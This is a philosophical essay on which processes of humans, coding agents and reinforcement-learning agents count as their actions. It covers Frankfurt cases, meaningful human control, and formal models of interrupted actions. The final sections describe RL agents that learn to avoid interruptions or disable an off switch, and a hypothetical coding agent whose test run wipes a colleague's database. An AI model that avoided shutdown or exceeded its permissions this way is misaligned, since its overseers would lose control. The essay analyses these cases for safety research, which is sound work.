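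Carruthers (2025), in *Mental Actions*, argues that even the spontaneous thoughts of a wandering mind are actions. In a post also called *Mental actions*, Carruthers compares mind-wandering to strolling aimlessly around an unfamiliar city. The stroll as a whole has no goal and is not an action, but every step and turn is one. Similarly, a person whose mind is wandering may talk to themselves, remember and imagine, and each of these is the person's action. The topic changes through unconscious decisions, which occur when a brain network appraises another thought as more relevant to the person's concerns than the current one.

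Carruthers gives two reasons why mind-wandering still feels passive. Everyone knows that walking is an action, but common sense is unclear about whether remembering or wondering is one. A walker can also usually say why they turned up a street, perhaps because a shop sign made them curious, whereas someone who finds themselves thinking about Nebraska can only guess at the reason afterwards.

Carruthers denies that decisions are actions. In one kind of experiment, people watch moving dots and press one key if the overall motion is to the right and another if it is to the left. Activity builds up in two competing groups of neurons, and whichever group reaches a threshold first determines which key the person will press. Carruthers takes the decision to be the crossing of the threshold, which takes no significant time and nobody controls. A critic could say that the decision is the whole build-up,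 which does take time. It is also not obvious that choosing a career works the same way as judging dots.

Carruthers's comparison also leaves it unclear whether the person or a part of the brain shifts attention in mind-wandering. The walker sees the sign and turns, but in mind-wandering a brain network compares thoughts the person is unaware of. If the resulting shift of attention is something the person does, we need a reason to say that visual binding is not.

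### Hyman's criterion and Bianchi's repair

John Hyman proposes a criterion for such cases. He thinks of a human being as a colony of cells organised into systems with powers of their own, rather like a university. No office, lecturer or exam board can award a degree alone, but the university can because its parts work together. Similarly, an action belongs to the whole human being only when it results from the functionally integrated operations of the cognitive and motor systems, which means that the systems interact and that the function of their interaction is to serve the organism as a whole. Ducking, smiling and talking in one's sleep meet this criterion even if no intention lies behind them, but heartbeats do not.

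Bianchi objects that some actions are purely mental. A person can do a complex calculation in their head, imagine a sunset, or conclude that Glaucon's theory of justice in Plato's *Republic* is false, apparently without using the motor system. Research does connect thought with the motor system. People who imagine speaking slightly contract their speech muscles, and Parkinson's disease slows imagined movements as well as real ones. Bianchi answers that motor activity may accompany a thought without producing it, and that little of this research concerns abstract ideas such as justice. The idea of a completely paralysed person who can still reason is also coherent.

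Hyman could drop the motor system from the criterion when applying it to thought, but the criterion would then include too much. Visual binding also results from the integrated workings of the cognitive system, and so does becoming upset at an insult, which is something a person undergoes. The original criterion has a similar problem with fear. The sight of a snake sets off changes that involve thought, sensation and movement, yet the person does not seem to bring them about.

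To repair this account, Bianchi proposes that an action belongs to the whole human agent when it results from the executive system's integration of the other subsystems. Mental arithmetic needs the executive system to hold the numbers in mind and shut out distractions, while visual binding, the knee reflex and ordinary breathing do not depend on it. Many executive processes are unconscious, so this criterion does not reintroduce the will under another name.

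Bianchi also wants to count Hyman's unintended actions as actions, and argues that a boxer who ducks a punch is using executive functions to watch the opponent and ignore the crowd. That seems right for the boxer, but it is less convincing for a pedestrian who ducks a stray football, since the pedestrian wasn't doing a task that the ducking could be part of.

### A capacity to guide

Bianchi draws on Denis Buehler's fuller explanation of how executive control could make a process the individual's own. In *Agential capacities*, Buehler (2022) begins with a weakness in causal theories of action. Many of these theories add a feedback mechanism, which compares what the body is doing with what the person intends and corrects any difference. They do not explain why this mechanism's work should count as guidance by the person, since thermostats and the glands that regulate hormones also have feedback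 mechanisms.

Buehler's main example is a birdwatcher searching the trees for a robin. The visual system keeps a priority map, which assigns a value to each location in view, and attention moves to the location with the highest value. A sudden flash can capture attention in about 120 milliseconds, whereas a shift that serves the person's goals takes about 300. The two influences often compete. When people search a display for a green diamond, a single red shape among green ones can divert their eyes, and their path sometimes bends towards it before another process suppresses the pull. The searchers are still guiding the search, though less efficiently.

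The executive system regulates this competition in light of the goal. Buehler divides its work into four functions: switching between tasks, maintaining information, allocating resources and inhibiting interference. Together these functions coordinate the individual's parts, integrate information from many sources and compensate for disturbances, which Buehler takes to be the marks of guidance. They also connect the search to the birdwatcher's beliefs and intentions, so that she can change her strategy or give up. The power to stop is only one component of this capacity for guidance.

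Buehler supports the claim with two kinds of evidence. When people guide their search for a target, recordings of their brain activity show signs of working memory and inhibition. When experimenters burden working memory with another task, this guidance gets worse, so people search more slowly and distractors draw their attention more.

Buehler argues that the executive system constitutes the human capacity to guide visual attention, but does not claim that every possible agent needs one. In *Guidance of Visual Attention*, Buehler conjectures that whenever any agent guides an act, some central structure unifies its different capacities, but says this structure need not be an executive system or even psychological. Bianchi similarly extends the revised criterion to any complex agent with an executive system or a functional analogue, and cites evidence of such analogues in some birds and crocodilians.

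### What could play the executive role in an AI agent

In a coding agent, the model and the harness together perform functions similar to all four of Buehler's, though no single component corresponds to the executive system.

| Function | Birdwatcher | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | Activates the memories and eye movements that the search needs | The model changes its plan or calls a different tool |
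| Maintenance | Keeps an image of a robin in working memory | The text preserves the programmer's request, which the model processes again as it continues |
| Resource allocation | Strengthens the image of the robin against irrelevant memories | The model reasons at greater length or starts a subagent; the harness sets time limits |
| Inhibition | Suppresses the pull of a yellow flower | The model drops a line of reasoning or cancels a command; the harness refuses a request that lacks permission |

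The harness alone is a poor candidate for the executive role. It can stop more processes than the model can, but it often does so by a fixed rule, such as a time limit that ends a test run whether the run is useless or about to reveal the bug. The model is better at relating a process to the goal, but it depends on the text to preserve its plans and on the harness to carry them out. The best candidate is therefore the whole loop, in which the model reads the goal and the latest results, chooses a step, and gets the outcome back from the harness. The loop can be the executive even though it is spread across several parts, because Bianchi's executive system is also a collection of organised parts. But if the loop is the executive, the agent includes at least some of the harness.

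A forward pass is one small operation within this loop. On Bianchi's criterion, it contributes to the integration but is not something the whole agent does. Wu's account leads to a similar conclusion if an agent's goals can serve as intentions. When the agent cancels the tests, it controls the event as a cancellation, and the forward passes that produce each token are automatic parts of that event, like the muscle contractions in tying a shoelace. A model that could direct its own activations towards a goal would complicate this, and experimenters have begun to test whether models can.

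The reasoning trace has a better claim to be the agent's action. Strawson would say that the programmer's request sets the topic and the tokens simply arrive, so only an occasional change of direction could be an action. Wu would say that the agent controls the trace insofar as it is an attempt to work out how to restart the tests safely, but that the choice of words is automatic. On the executive view, the trace counts as the agent's own thinking if the goal determines what the agent pursues and what it drops. If the agent began by thinking about the tests and drifted into the history of the tax code, its thinking would resemble mind-wandering. Irving would say that it lacked guidance, but Carruthers might still count each step as an action.

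A trace can appear to exercise executive control without doing so. Millière and Buckner's evidence that an illogical trace can still precede a correct answer gives some reason for caution. Buehler's two-way evidence suggests a way to check. Researchers could delete the plan from an agent's trace and see whether the agent's later steps became less coordinated. They could also give the agent a task with more distractions and see whether it relied more on the plan. If neither change had an effect, the written plan would probably be a by-product of the agent's behaviour, much as Bianchi suspects that some motor activity is a by-product of thought.

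### Who performs a subagent's acts

Suppose the subagent searching for other copies of the tax bug finds one in the invoicing code and fixes it. The main agent started the subagent and could have cancelled it at any time, so one might conclude that the main agent fixed the bug.

The main agent's power to cancel a subagent's search is weak support for counting the search as the main agent's own action. In Claude Code, the main agent sees only the subagent's final result, so while the search is running it cannot notice errors and compensate for them, or combine the findings with what it already knows. The subagent can do both, and it chooses which files to open and which leads to abandon. By Buehler's marks of guidance, the subagent guides the search.

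The main agent still does something by means of the subagent. In Peacocke's example, someone pulls a funny face to make their niece laugh. Making her laugh is that person's intentional action, but the niece does the laughing. In the same way, the main agent had the program searched, and the subagent searched it. Kelley's explanatory condition allows this kind of control because it lets an agent use outside things as means. But an aim explains only some of what follows from it. If the subagent also deleted a file that it mistook for a duplicate, the main agent's aim of finding bugs would not make the deletion the main agent's intentional action, though the main agent might have written the instructions carelessly.

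Another possibility is that the two are parts of one larger agent. In Hyman's example, a university awards degrees through people who are themselves agents, and a team of AI agents might correct a program in the same sense. Bianchi thinks this is easiest to defend when an executive part coordinates the others, as a board of directors does in a company. A main agent comes close to this when it divides a job among five subagents, compares their results and sends two of them back to look again. It does much less to integrate the parts when it starts a single subagent and waits. Bianchi accepts that groups without an executive part, such as an anarchist commune, may also act, but says their actions would need a different explanation.

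Delegation by itself does not make the search a joint action either. *Joint Guidance* (Mattei, 2025) describes two climbers, Alice and Bob, who plan to lean back from a cliff on the count of three. At "three", both faint from fear, slump into the right position, and descend as planned. Their shared intention caused the descent, but they did not perform it together, because neither was guiding it. Mattei argues that people guide something jointly when they represent the task as shared and have a sense of commitment to each other. A subagent that receives one instruction and returns one result need not represent the main agent's part in the work, and it is doubtful that either has anything like a sense of commitment.

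The answer could change with the design of the harness. If the main agent received each of the subagent's steps as it happened and redirected the search whenever it strayed, the main agent would be guiding the search and not just using its result. There would then be a much stronger case for counting the search as the main agent's own action.

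## When someone else holds the power to stop

The programmer who gave the coding agent its task can halt it at any moment, but for most of the run does not. This power might mean that the agent's acts are not its own, or even that they are the programmer's. Philosophers have debated a human version of this situation since Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) attacked the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise.

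### The intervener who never intervenes

In Frankfurt's story, a man called Black wants Jones to do something, such as kill Smith. Black prefers not to reveal his involvement, so he waits while Jones makes up his mind. He can tell from a twitch in Jones's face what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will make him decide and act as Black wishes, by a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of his brain. Jones decides to kill Smith for his own reasons and does so, and Black does nothing.

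Jones could not have done otherwise, yet most readers agree with Frankfurt that he is just as responsible as he would have been without Black. Black's presence doesn't explain why Jones acted, since everything would have happened the same way without him. Frankfurt draws the same lesson from threats. Suppose someone decides to do something and is then threatened with terrible harm if they don't do it. The threat excuses them if they are so terrified that they forget their earlier decision and act because of the threat, but not if they act entirely on that decision, even if they would otherwise have given in to the threat. Frankfurt therefore replaces the old principle with a narrower one, that people are not responsible for what they did if they did it *only because* they could not have done otherwise.

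*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) supports this verdict with a causal model, a set of equations that describe what depends on what. In the paper's version, Jones poisons Smith. If he hadn't, Black would have manipulated him into shooting Smith. Either the poisoning or Black's plan would kill Smith, but only the poisoning happens, so Jones is responsible for a death he could not have prevented.

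The story is about responsibility, but it also bears on action, because Jones can hardly be responsible for killing Smith unless he killed him. Some philosophers reject Frankfurt's conclusion about responsibility. Vihvelin (2000), in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, argues that such stories should not persuade anyone who starts from the common-sense view that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. A reader can agree with Vihvelin and still hold that Jones killed Smith.

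Frankfurt adds that a machine could take Black's place. A harness that checks each command against a list of forbidden ones, and lets this one through, is rather like that machine. A stop button threatens the agent's ownership of its action less than Black threatens Jones's, because Black leaves Jones no way to avoid killing Smith, while the button leaves the agent free not to act and only prevents it from finishing what the user objects to. If the killing is still Jones's own action when Black doesn't intervene, the test run is still the agent's own action when nobody presses the button.

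### A conflict between Frankfurt's two papers

Di Nucci, in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, argues that this story is incompatible with Frankfurt's later account of action as guidance. The story requires that Jones kill Smith whether or not Black steps in. But if Black steps in and takes control of Jones's brain, Jones cannot prevent, adjust or inhibit his movements. He does not guide them, so on the guidance account they are not his actions. Black kills Smith, using Jones much as a policeman uses a baton. In that case Jones was going to spare Smith and did not kill him, which Di Nucci counts as avoiding the killing. So Jones had an alternative, and the story no longer shows that people can be responsible without one.

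Black might intervene less drastically. A passenger who sees the driver about to miss an exit can grab the wheel, point the car at the exit and let go, and the driver is still driving. Di Nucci replies that Jones, once free, would return to his original plan of sparing Smith, so Black would have to keep grabbing the wheel, which amounts to taking over. This reply is less convincing if the intervention changes what Jones wants, since he would then have no such plan to return to.

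Users of coding agents can correct the agent or take over from it. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes an agent's choice of its next action with the formula aₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | g, τ≤ₜ). The agent draws the action from its policy π, given its goal g and the trace τ, which is the record so far of its actions, their results and any reasoning it wrote down. When a user types a correction, it becomes part of the trace, and the agent still chooses its next action. If the user opens a terminal and types the commands instead, those commands are the user's actions.

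Di Nucci's main argument concerns cases where Black steps in, but he suggests in a footnote that on the guidance account even an idle Black takes part, because he can still correct or inhibit what Jones does. Jones's own guidance also looks doubtful, since Frankfurt requires a person to be in a position to intervene effectively, and Jones cannot call off the killing. But Black blocks only a change of mind. If Smith moved, Jones could still adjust his aim, and adjustments of that sort keep an act on course. Jones therefore seems to guide the killing, though he would not if Black blocked every correction, down to the steadying of his hand. He still fails Levy's stricter test, which requires the opportunity to stop.

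Kelley considers a harsher case, without discussing Di Nucci. Someone raises an arm while an intervener does nothing, but the intervener would have stopped them if their aim or the circumstances had been even slightly different. The movement therefore seems to fail Kelley's modal condition, which excludes luck. Kelley answers that we should also ask what would have happened without the intervener. The person's aim explains why the arm went up, so without the intervener it would also have gone up in many slightly different situations. Those situations are more remote because they lack the intervener, so the person's control is deficient, but it is still sufficient for action.

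Kelley's reply needs a reason for imagining away the intervener and not other obstacles. Otherwise a darts novice who hits the bullseye by luck could claim control by imagining away her own poor aim. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility provides a reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) explain in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that the theory uses alternative scenarios to test a disposition of the mechanism that actually produced the act, and that the person need not be able to bring those scenarios about. The idle intervener is not part of the mechanism that raised the arm, whereas the novice's aim is part of the mechanism that threw the dart. With this addition, Kelley's reply seems right. Researchers could apply the same test to an AI agent by switching off the monitor in a sealed copy of the system and checking whether the agent's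 commands still vary with its goals.

### The user as coasting driver

Frankfurt argues that a driver coasting downhill guides the car because he is ready to intervene. If so, a programmer who watches the agent's output with a finger over the Escape key also seems to be guiding the agent. The problem is that the agent's work would then be the programmer's action.

By the same reasoning, Black would count as Smith's killer even in the version of the story where he did nothing. Black is a bad man for being ready to intervene, but he isn't the killer. The agent's acts would also belong to everyone able to shut it down, including the company that runs the server. And a programmer who glanced at a phone would briefly stop owning those acts, though nothing in the agent's work had changed.

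A coasting car, unlike a coding agent, also cannot correct itself. If a dog runs into the road, only the driver can respond, whereas the agent reads its test results and revises its plan. The driver can also steer, while a stop button can only end the agent's run. Better tools narrow this second difference. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes one, VibeTrace, which lets users inspect a coding agent's run, follow how its steps depend on each other, and intervene where a problem arises. Yet even a full set of controls would not settle whose action it is. A learner is still the one driving when an instructor has a second brake pedal and is ready to intervene throughout the lesson.

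Kelley separates controlling a movement from making it one's own action. Training can give an owner more control over a dog's barking, but the barking is still not the owner's action, because Kelley counts only changes in an agent as that agent's actions. Kelley treats this as an assumption and notes that someone who rejects it could build a version of the theory in which an agent's actions can include the movements of others. Even in that version, what an AI agent does would count as the user's action only if the user controlled it, and a stop button may not provide enough control.

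When an outside mechanism is involved, control also requires using it as a means. In Kelley's example, a doctor taps the knee of a patient who intends to kick. The patient does not control the kick, because they are not using the doctor as a means. For Kelley, people use an outside mechanism as a means when they aim to reach their goal through it and this aim helps explain why they succeed. A patient who relied on the doctor in this way would share control of the kick. The patient might control it only as a kick, while the doctor also controlled its force.

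The programmer passes this test for the repair of the tax calculation, because they gave the agent the task to get the bug fixed, and that is why it got fixed. A system administrator who can kill any process on the machine, but has never heard of the tax bug, has the same power to stop the agent and does not control the repair. The programmer would still be using the agent if the interrupt key were broken. The programmer controlled the work as a repair, but not as a test run on the team's database, which they neither wanted nor expected.

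The agent can share control with the programmer and still be the one who acts. Kelley points out that the host of a potluck dinner only partly controls it because the guests bring the food, but hosting it is still the host's action. In another example, Venita kicks a ball by moving her leg with a handheld remote control. If we learned that somebody else had to approve every button she pressed, we would know more about how she kicks, but we would still say that she kicks.

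A coding agent that must ask permission before each command is in much the same position as Venita. The agent chooses which command to propose, and the user decides whether it runs. If the user starts rewriting the commands, more of the choice shifts to the user, who may not notice how much. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) recommends that the interface make clear, before, during and after an intervention, how the person and the system share control and responsibility.

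### Tracking and tracing

A user can approve a hundred commands without reading any of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out two conditions that a system must meet to remain under meaningful human control, which keeps people responsible for what the system does. They developed the conditions for autonomous weapons but intend them to apply more widely. They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on may have too little information, or too few options, to control anything that matters.

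Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts were different, the system's behaviour would change to fit. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that people know something only if their belief would have changed had the facts been different. To illustrate a failure of tracking, they describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Its answers were good, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a coding agent that leaves the team's database alone only because it has no password is not tracking the programmer's reason, which is that other people need the data.

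The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do, and also that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects. The same person must meet both parts, so the condition fails if a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commander will answer for its use, while the commander accepts this role but overestimates the weapon.

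A person can also be responsible because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible because they chose to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to pilots, who normally defer to an automatic collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. The pilot has a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that the system will allow them to do what they ought to do. The designers have a duty to make that check possible.

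Neither condition mentions a power to stop. A commander could in principle meet both without approving each attack, and someone holding a stop button could meet neither. This matters more as agents take on longer tasks. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI secretary that deals with dozens of messages an hour. If its owner approved each reply, there would be little point in having it, but a periodic review of overall patterns would be too coarse to protect what the owner cares about. The paper proposes that the owner first set rules, values and conditions for calling in a human, then inspect the results and revise those terms. This is partly meant to make agents track distal reasons, the broad plans and commitments behind a task, as well as proximal ones such as the intention to send this draft. The coding agent responded well to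 the request to fix a function, but at first missed the programmer's broader commitment not to damage colleagues' work.

Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that "reasons" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, and a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella to work because they wrongly believe it will rain has only the motivating kind. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons, because even an addict with irresistible desires acts on motivating reasons, and theories like Fischer and Ravizza's are partly meant to explain why the addict lacks control.

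Under many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a moral reason for one person is a reason for everybody. The programmer, the administrator and the tool's designers would then all have the same reason against the test run, namely the danger to a colleague's records. An agent that responded to this danger would be tracking all their reasons, so we could not use tracking to tell which of them was responsible.

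On the reply that Veluwenkamp finds most plausible, tracking would establish only whether the system responds to the right reasons and facts, and tracing alone would determine who is responsible. Some supporters of the framework had hoped that tracking would also identify the responsible person. Giving up that hope seems acceptable, since a system can respond to good reasons without anyone having taken charge of it.

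Even with this repair, the conditions don't establish whose action something was. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, distinguishes attributability, answerability and accountability. Attributability concerns whose action it was and how far it reflects their values, answerability concerns who should explain it, and accountability concerns who deserves blame or praise. An owner can be answerable for an act that was not theirs. Baum and colleagues hold that people who deploy agents are answerable for the results even without fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. That reason would apply equally if the agent had performed the act entirely on its own.

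### The user who pauses and the user who does not

In the running example, the programmer presses the interrupt key while the agent is reasoning about how to restart the tests. Halting the agent is the programmer's action, but it doesn't make the earlier reasoning the programmer's action too, because the agent would have reasoned the same way with nobody watching.

When someone else stops the agent, it has not refrained from whatever it was about to do. Di Nucci imagines the Earth imploding just before Jones can kill Smith. Jones does not kill Smith, but he has not avoided killing him either, because the outcome was not up to him. Likewise, if the agent was about to point the tests at the team's database again, it deserves no credit for not doing so. It does deserve credit for cancelling the first run, because it did that itself.

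Suppose the agent never noticed its mistake, nobody pressed the key, and the tests wiped a colleague's records. The programmer may have recognised the database and let the tests run to save time, seen the output scroll past too quickly to identify the database, or been at lunch. In each case the agent had the same goal, read the same output and issued the same command, so running the tests was its action in all three cases or in none.

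The programmer who recognised the database decided to let the run continue, and the colleague can fairly blame them for that decision. The one who saw only a blur of text could have stopped the run, but may not have known enough to judge when to do so. Veluwenkamp makes this point about people who can pause a system without enough information to assess it. For the programmer at lunch, any responsibility traces back to their giving the agent the database password that morning, or to whoever designed a tool that did not show which database it was using.

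## How formal models of agents treat interrupted actions

Philosophers disagree about which of a coding agent's processes are its actions. In reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn by trial and error, the designer lists the agent's possible actions in advance. The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action from the list. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. Later rewards usually count for less in this total. A reward that arrives k steps later is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

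An action in this model takes exactly one time step, so nothing can happen partway through it. The model also assumes that whatever action the agent picks takes effect, so it has no role for an overseer who intervenes. Researchers have since added interruption in several ways, each of which required them to decide which parts of an interrupted process to assign to the agent.

### Actions that take many steps

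*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced options, courses of action that can last many time steps. They let an agent plan at different scales, from travelling to another city, to calling a taxi for the trip, to contracting the muscles that dial the number. An option has three parts: the states in which it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state. An option for opening a door might start only where there is a door, consist of reaching for the knob and turning it, and end when the door is open. An ordinary action is an option that always ends after one step.

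Earlier methods required the agent to finish any long action, or option, that it began. Sutton and colleagues let it reconsider at every step. Q(s, o) is the reward the agent can expect from state s if it carries option o through to its end and then follows its usual policy. V(s) is the reward it can expect if it drops o now and chooses again by the same policy. The agent interrupts o whenever Q(s, o) < V(s).

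Suppose a coding agent loses one point per minute, the full test suite takes 40 minutes, and fixing a bug takes five. Ten minutes into a run, the agent sees a bug in the output and will have to rerun the whole suite after fixing it. If it carries on, it will spend 30 more minutes on useless tests, five on the repair and 40 on retesting, so Q = −75. If it stops now, it will spend time only on the repair and the retest, so V = −45. The agent should stop, which saves 30 minutes. If one run in five reveals such a bug at that point, being able to interrupt saves an average of six minutes per run.

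Sutton and colleagues prove that the rule never lowers expected reward. Suppose an agent applies the rule only to its first option and then returns to its original policy. When the rule triggers, the agent exchanges Q for a larger V, and otherwise nothing changes. Its expected reward therefore cannot fall, and the same argument then applies to its second option, its third, and so on. If there is any chance that the rule will trigger, the agent's expected reward rises.

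In one of their demonstrations, an agent crosses an open space using options that each take it to a landmark. It needs 600 steps if it must reach every landmark on its route, and 474 if it can turn towards the next one early. The best possible route takes 425. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) extends the interruption rule to agents that maximise average reward per step.

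The proof assumes that Q and V are accurate, and an agent with poor estimates might abandon a good run. The proof also covers only what the reward measures. If the reward depends on the minutes spent but not on a colleague's records, the rule gives the agent no reason to stop tests that are wiping the team's database.

In this theory, an option is an action whether or not the agent can interrupt it, and being able to interrupt it only makes it more useful. In the proof, an interruptible option is a new option with the same policy but a different termination condition. So when the agent stops the tests at minute ten, it has completed an action, which was to run the tests until they finished or a serious bug appeared. This description is plausible when the agent interrupts itself, because the condition for stopping was part of what the agent was doing. It does not fit cases where a programmer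 presses the interrupt key for their own reasons.

Sutton and colleagues also describe methods that let an agent learn about an option from any fragment of its execution. The agent can even learn about an option it never started, as long as some of its steps match those the option would have chosen. So learning about a course of action does not show that the agent performed it.

### The value of more thinking

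An agent can also decide whether to continue a line of thought. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) distinguishes external actions, such as opening a door, from internal ones, such as writing to memory, and notes that the two may compete for the same time and energy. Choosing between them is called metareasoning. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, applied metareasoning to the board game Othello. Their program soundly beat a standard search program that evaluated positions in the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

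Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, state the problem as a decision process of its own. The agent's state is the list of results its computations have produced so far. At each step it can pay a cost c for another computation, or it can stop and take the external action that currently looks best. If μᵢ is the expected utility of action i given the results so far, the value of a single computation E is

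VOC(E) = expected value of (maxᵢ μᵢ after E) − (maxᵢ μᵢ now) − c.

The first two terms differ only if the result could change the agent's choice, so thinking that could not change it only makes the agent worse off.

Suppose an agent must choose between an old patch that works half the time and a new patch whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A working patch scores 1, and each simulated trial of the new patch subtracts 0.01 from the score. If the first trial succeeds, with probability 1/2, the new patch's estimated success rate rises to 2/3 and the agent will choose it. If the trial fails, the estimate drops to 1/3 and the agent will use the old patch, which has an expected score of 1/2. The average of 2/3 and 1/2 is 7/12, so the trial raises the expected score by about 0.083, far more than the 0.01 it subtracts. Later trials shift the estimate less and less. Hay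 and colleagues prove that in this kind of problem the best strategy never runs more than λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 trials, where λ is the success rate of the known option and c is the amount each trial subtracts, which gives a limit of 22 trials in this example.

An agent that looks only one computation ahead tends to stop too early. If the old patch works 70% of the time, one successful trial raises the estimate for the new patch only to 67%, so the agent would still choose the old one and the first trial appears worthless. Two successes, which have a probability of one third, would raise the estimate to 75% and change the choice. A plan to run a second trial if the first succeeds therefore has an expected gain of about 0.017, which exceeds the average penalty of 0.015 for running the trials. Further computation is worthwhile here even though a single trial would not be.

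In some problems, there is no fixed limit on how long the best strategy keeps computing, because new results can keep cancelling old ones, but it is certain to stop eventually. Exact solutions are usually impractical to find, so Lieder, Callaway and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, trained agents to approximate them, using the fact that a computation's true value lies between its one-step value and the value of perfect information. Language-model agents have begun to use metareasoning too. The agent in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) explicitly decides which computation is worth doing next. At the main budget settings, it outperformed comparable agents without this step on all four benchmarks and with all three models.

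Metareasoning gives a reason to treat written reasoning differently from a forward pass. A model can write another paragraph or stop and answer, so something in the system selects between thinking and acting, whereas nothing in an ordinary model selects which multiplications to run within a forward pass. But the calculation that compares the agent's options is not itself one of those options. If the designer made it one, the agent would need a further calculation to decide whether to perform it. Some process therefore has to run without the agent having chosen it, which is close to Strawson's claim about human deliberation.

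### Interruptions from outside

An agent that a person can interrupt may learn to avoid interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, someone shuts it down and carries it in, so it receives nothing. Fetching a box therefore yields 0.5 on average, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors even though its owner values the outdoor work more. It might even learn to disable its stop button.

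Orseau and Armstrong attribute the problem to the robot's treating the shutdowns as part of its task. They therefore model an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy instead of an event in its environment. After a history h of observations and actions, the agent's behaviour is

INT(π)(a | h) = θ·I(h)·π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ·I(h))·π(a | h).

Here π is the policy the agent has learned, and π_INT is one the designers supply, such as backing away from a cliff. I(h) identifies the situations that call for an interruption, and θ limits how often the interruption takes effect. Orseau and Armstrong state that θ and I are part of the agent, not the environment, so the agent appears to decide for itself to back away.

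An agent is safely interruptible if its learned policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents learning at once.

A two-state example shows how safe interruptibility differs from maximising reward. In the first state, the agent can stay and earn 0.9 per step, or earn 1 by moving to the second state. There it earns 1 per step, but an interruption sends it back to the first state with no reward for that step. With γ = 0.5 and no interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, moving is worth no more than 1.75. An agent that takes interruptions into account therefore stays in the first state, where nobody interrupts it. A safely interruptible agent still prefers the second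 state, so its overseers keep interrupting it.

Whether an agent is safely interruptible can depend on one term in its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard rules for estimating the value of each action in each state. After every step, both update their estimates using the reward just received and the estimated value of a next action. Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimated value, whereas Sarsa uses the action actually taken next, even if an overseer forced it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update replaces the forced action with one drawn from the agent's own policy.

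The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so θ has to approach 1 gradually. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which include many of the methods used to train language models.

Although this framework places the interruption inside the agent, it gives little reason to call backing away from the cliff the robot's own action. The designers chose the interruption policy, and the robot's estimates of what was worth doing played no part in it. The robot is in the position of Frankfurt's Jones when Black takes over. Orseau and Armstrong placed the interruption inside the agent to keep it from distorting what the robot learns, which is a good engineering reason but has no bearing on whose action it was.

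### Replacing one action with another

An overseer might also change an agent's actions without stopping it. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) add a function to the standard model that gives the probability of each action being executed, given the agent's policy and the current state. They call the agent's chosen policy the virtual policy and the resulting behaviour the empirical policy. The two can differ because of a safety filter, a damaged motor or a human supervisor. A harness that swaps a forbidden command for a permitted one would also fit the model.

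Suppose a harness usually replaces "delete" with "archive". Q-learning credits the result to "archive", the command that ran, and bases its estimate for "delete" only on the occasions when a deletion went through. If those deletions went well, the agent will keep choosing to delete, however often the harness prevents it. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning learns the policy that would be best if nothing ever replaced the agent's actions.

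They compared four learning rules in two small simulated worlds. In one, a supervisor could stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled an off switch. In the other, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions were random.

| Learning rule | Action it treats as the agent's next one | Left the off switch alone | Avoided the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
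| Q-learning | The best one available | Yes | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | One drawn from the agent's own policy | Yes | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one executed, even if it is a replacement | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | None; the rule compares whole policies by total reward | No | Yes |

The first two rules ignore replacement, so they gave the agent no reason to disable the switch or stay sober. The other two adapt to replacement, so they gave the agent reason to do both. Empirical Sarsa adapts only in part, because it accounts for replacements at later steps but not at the current one.

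Langlois and Everitt explain that an agent could behave well in both worlds if its designer treated the supervisor's stop as replacing the agent's action, but the drunken stumbling as a change in the world. In the whisky world, the designer would record the move as the agent chose it, before the drink altered it. A Q-learning agent would then learn that moves go wrong after drinking, and would avoid the bottle. The same physical event can therefore count as interference with the agent's action or as a consequence of it, depending on what the designer records.

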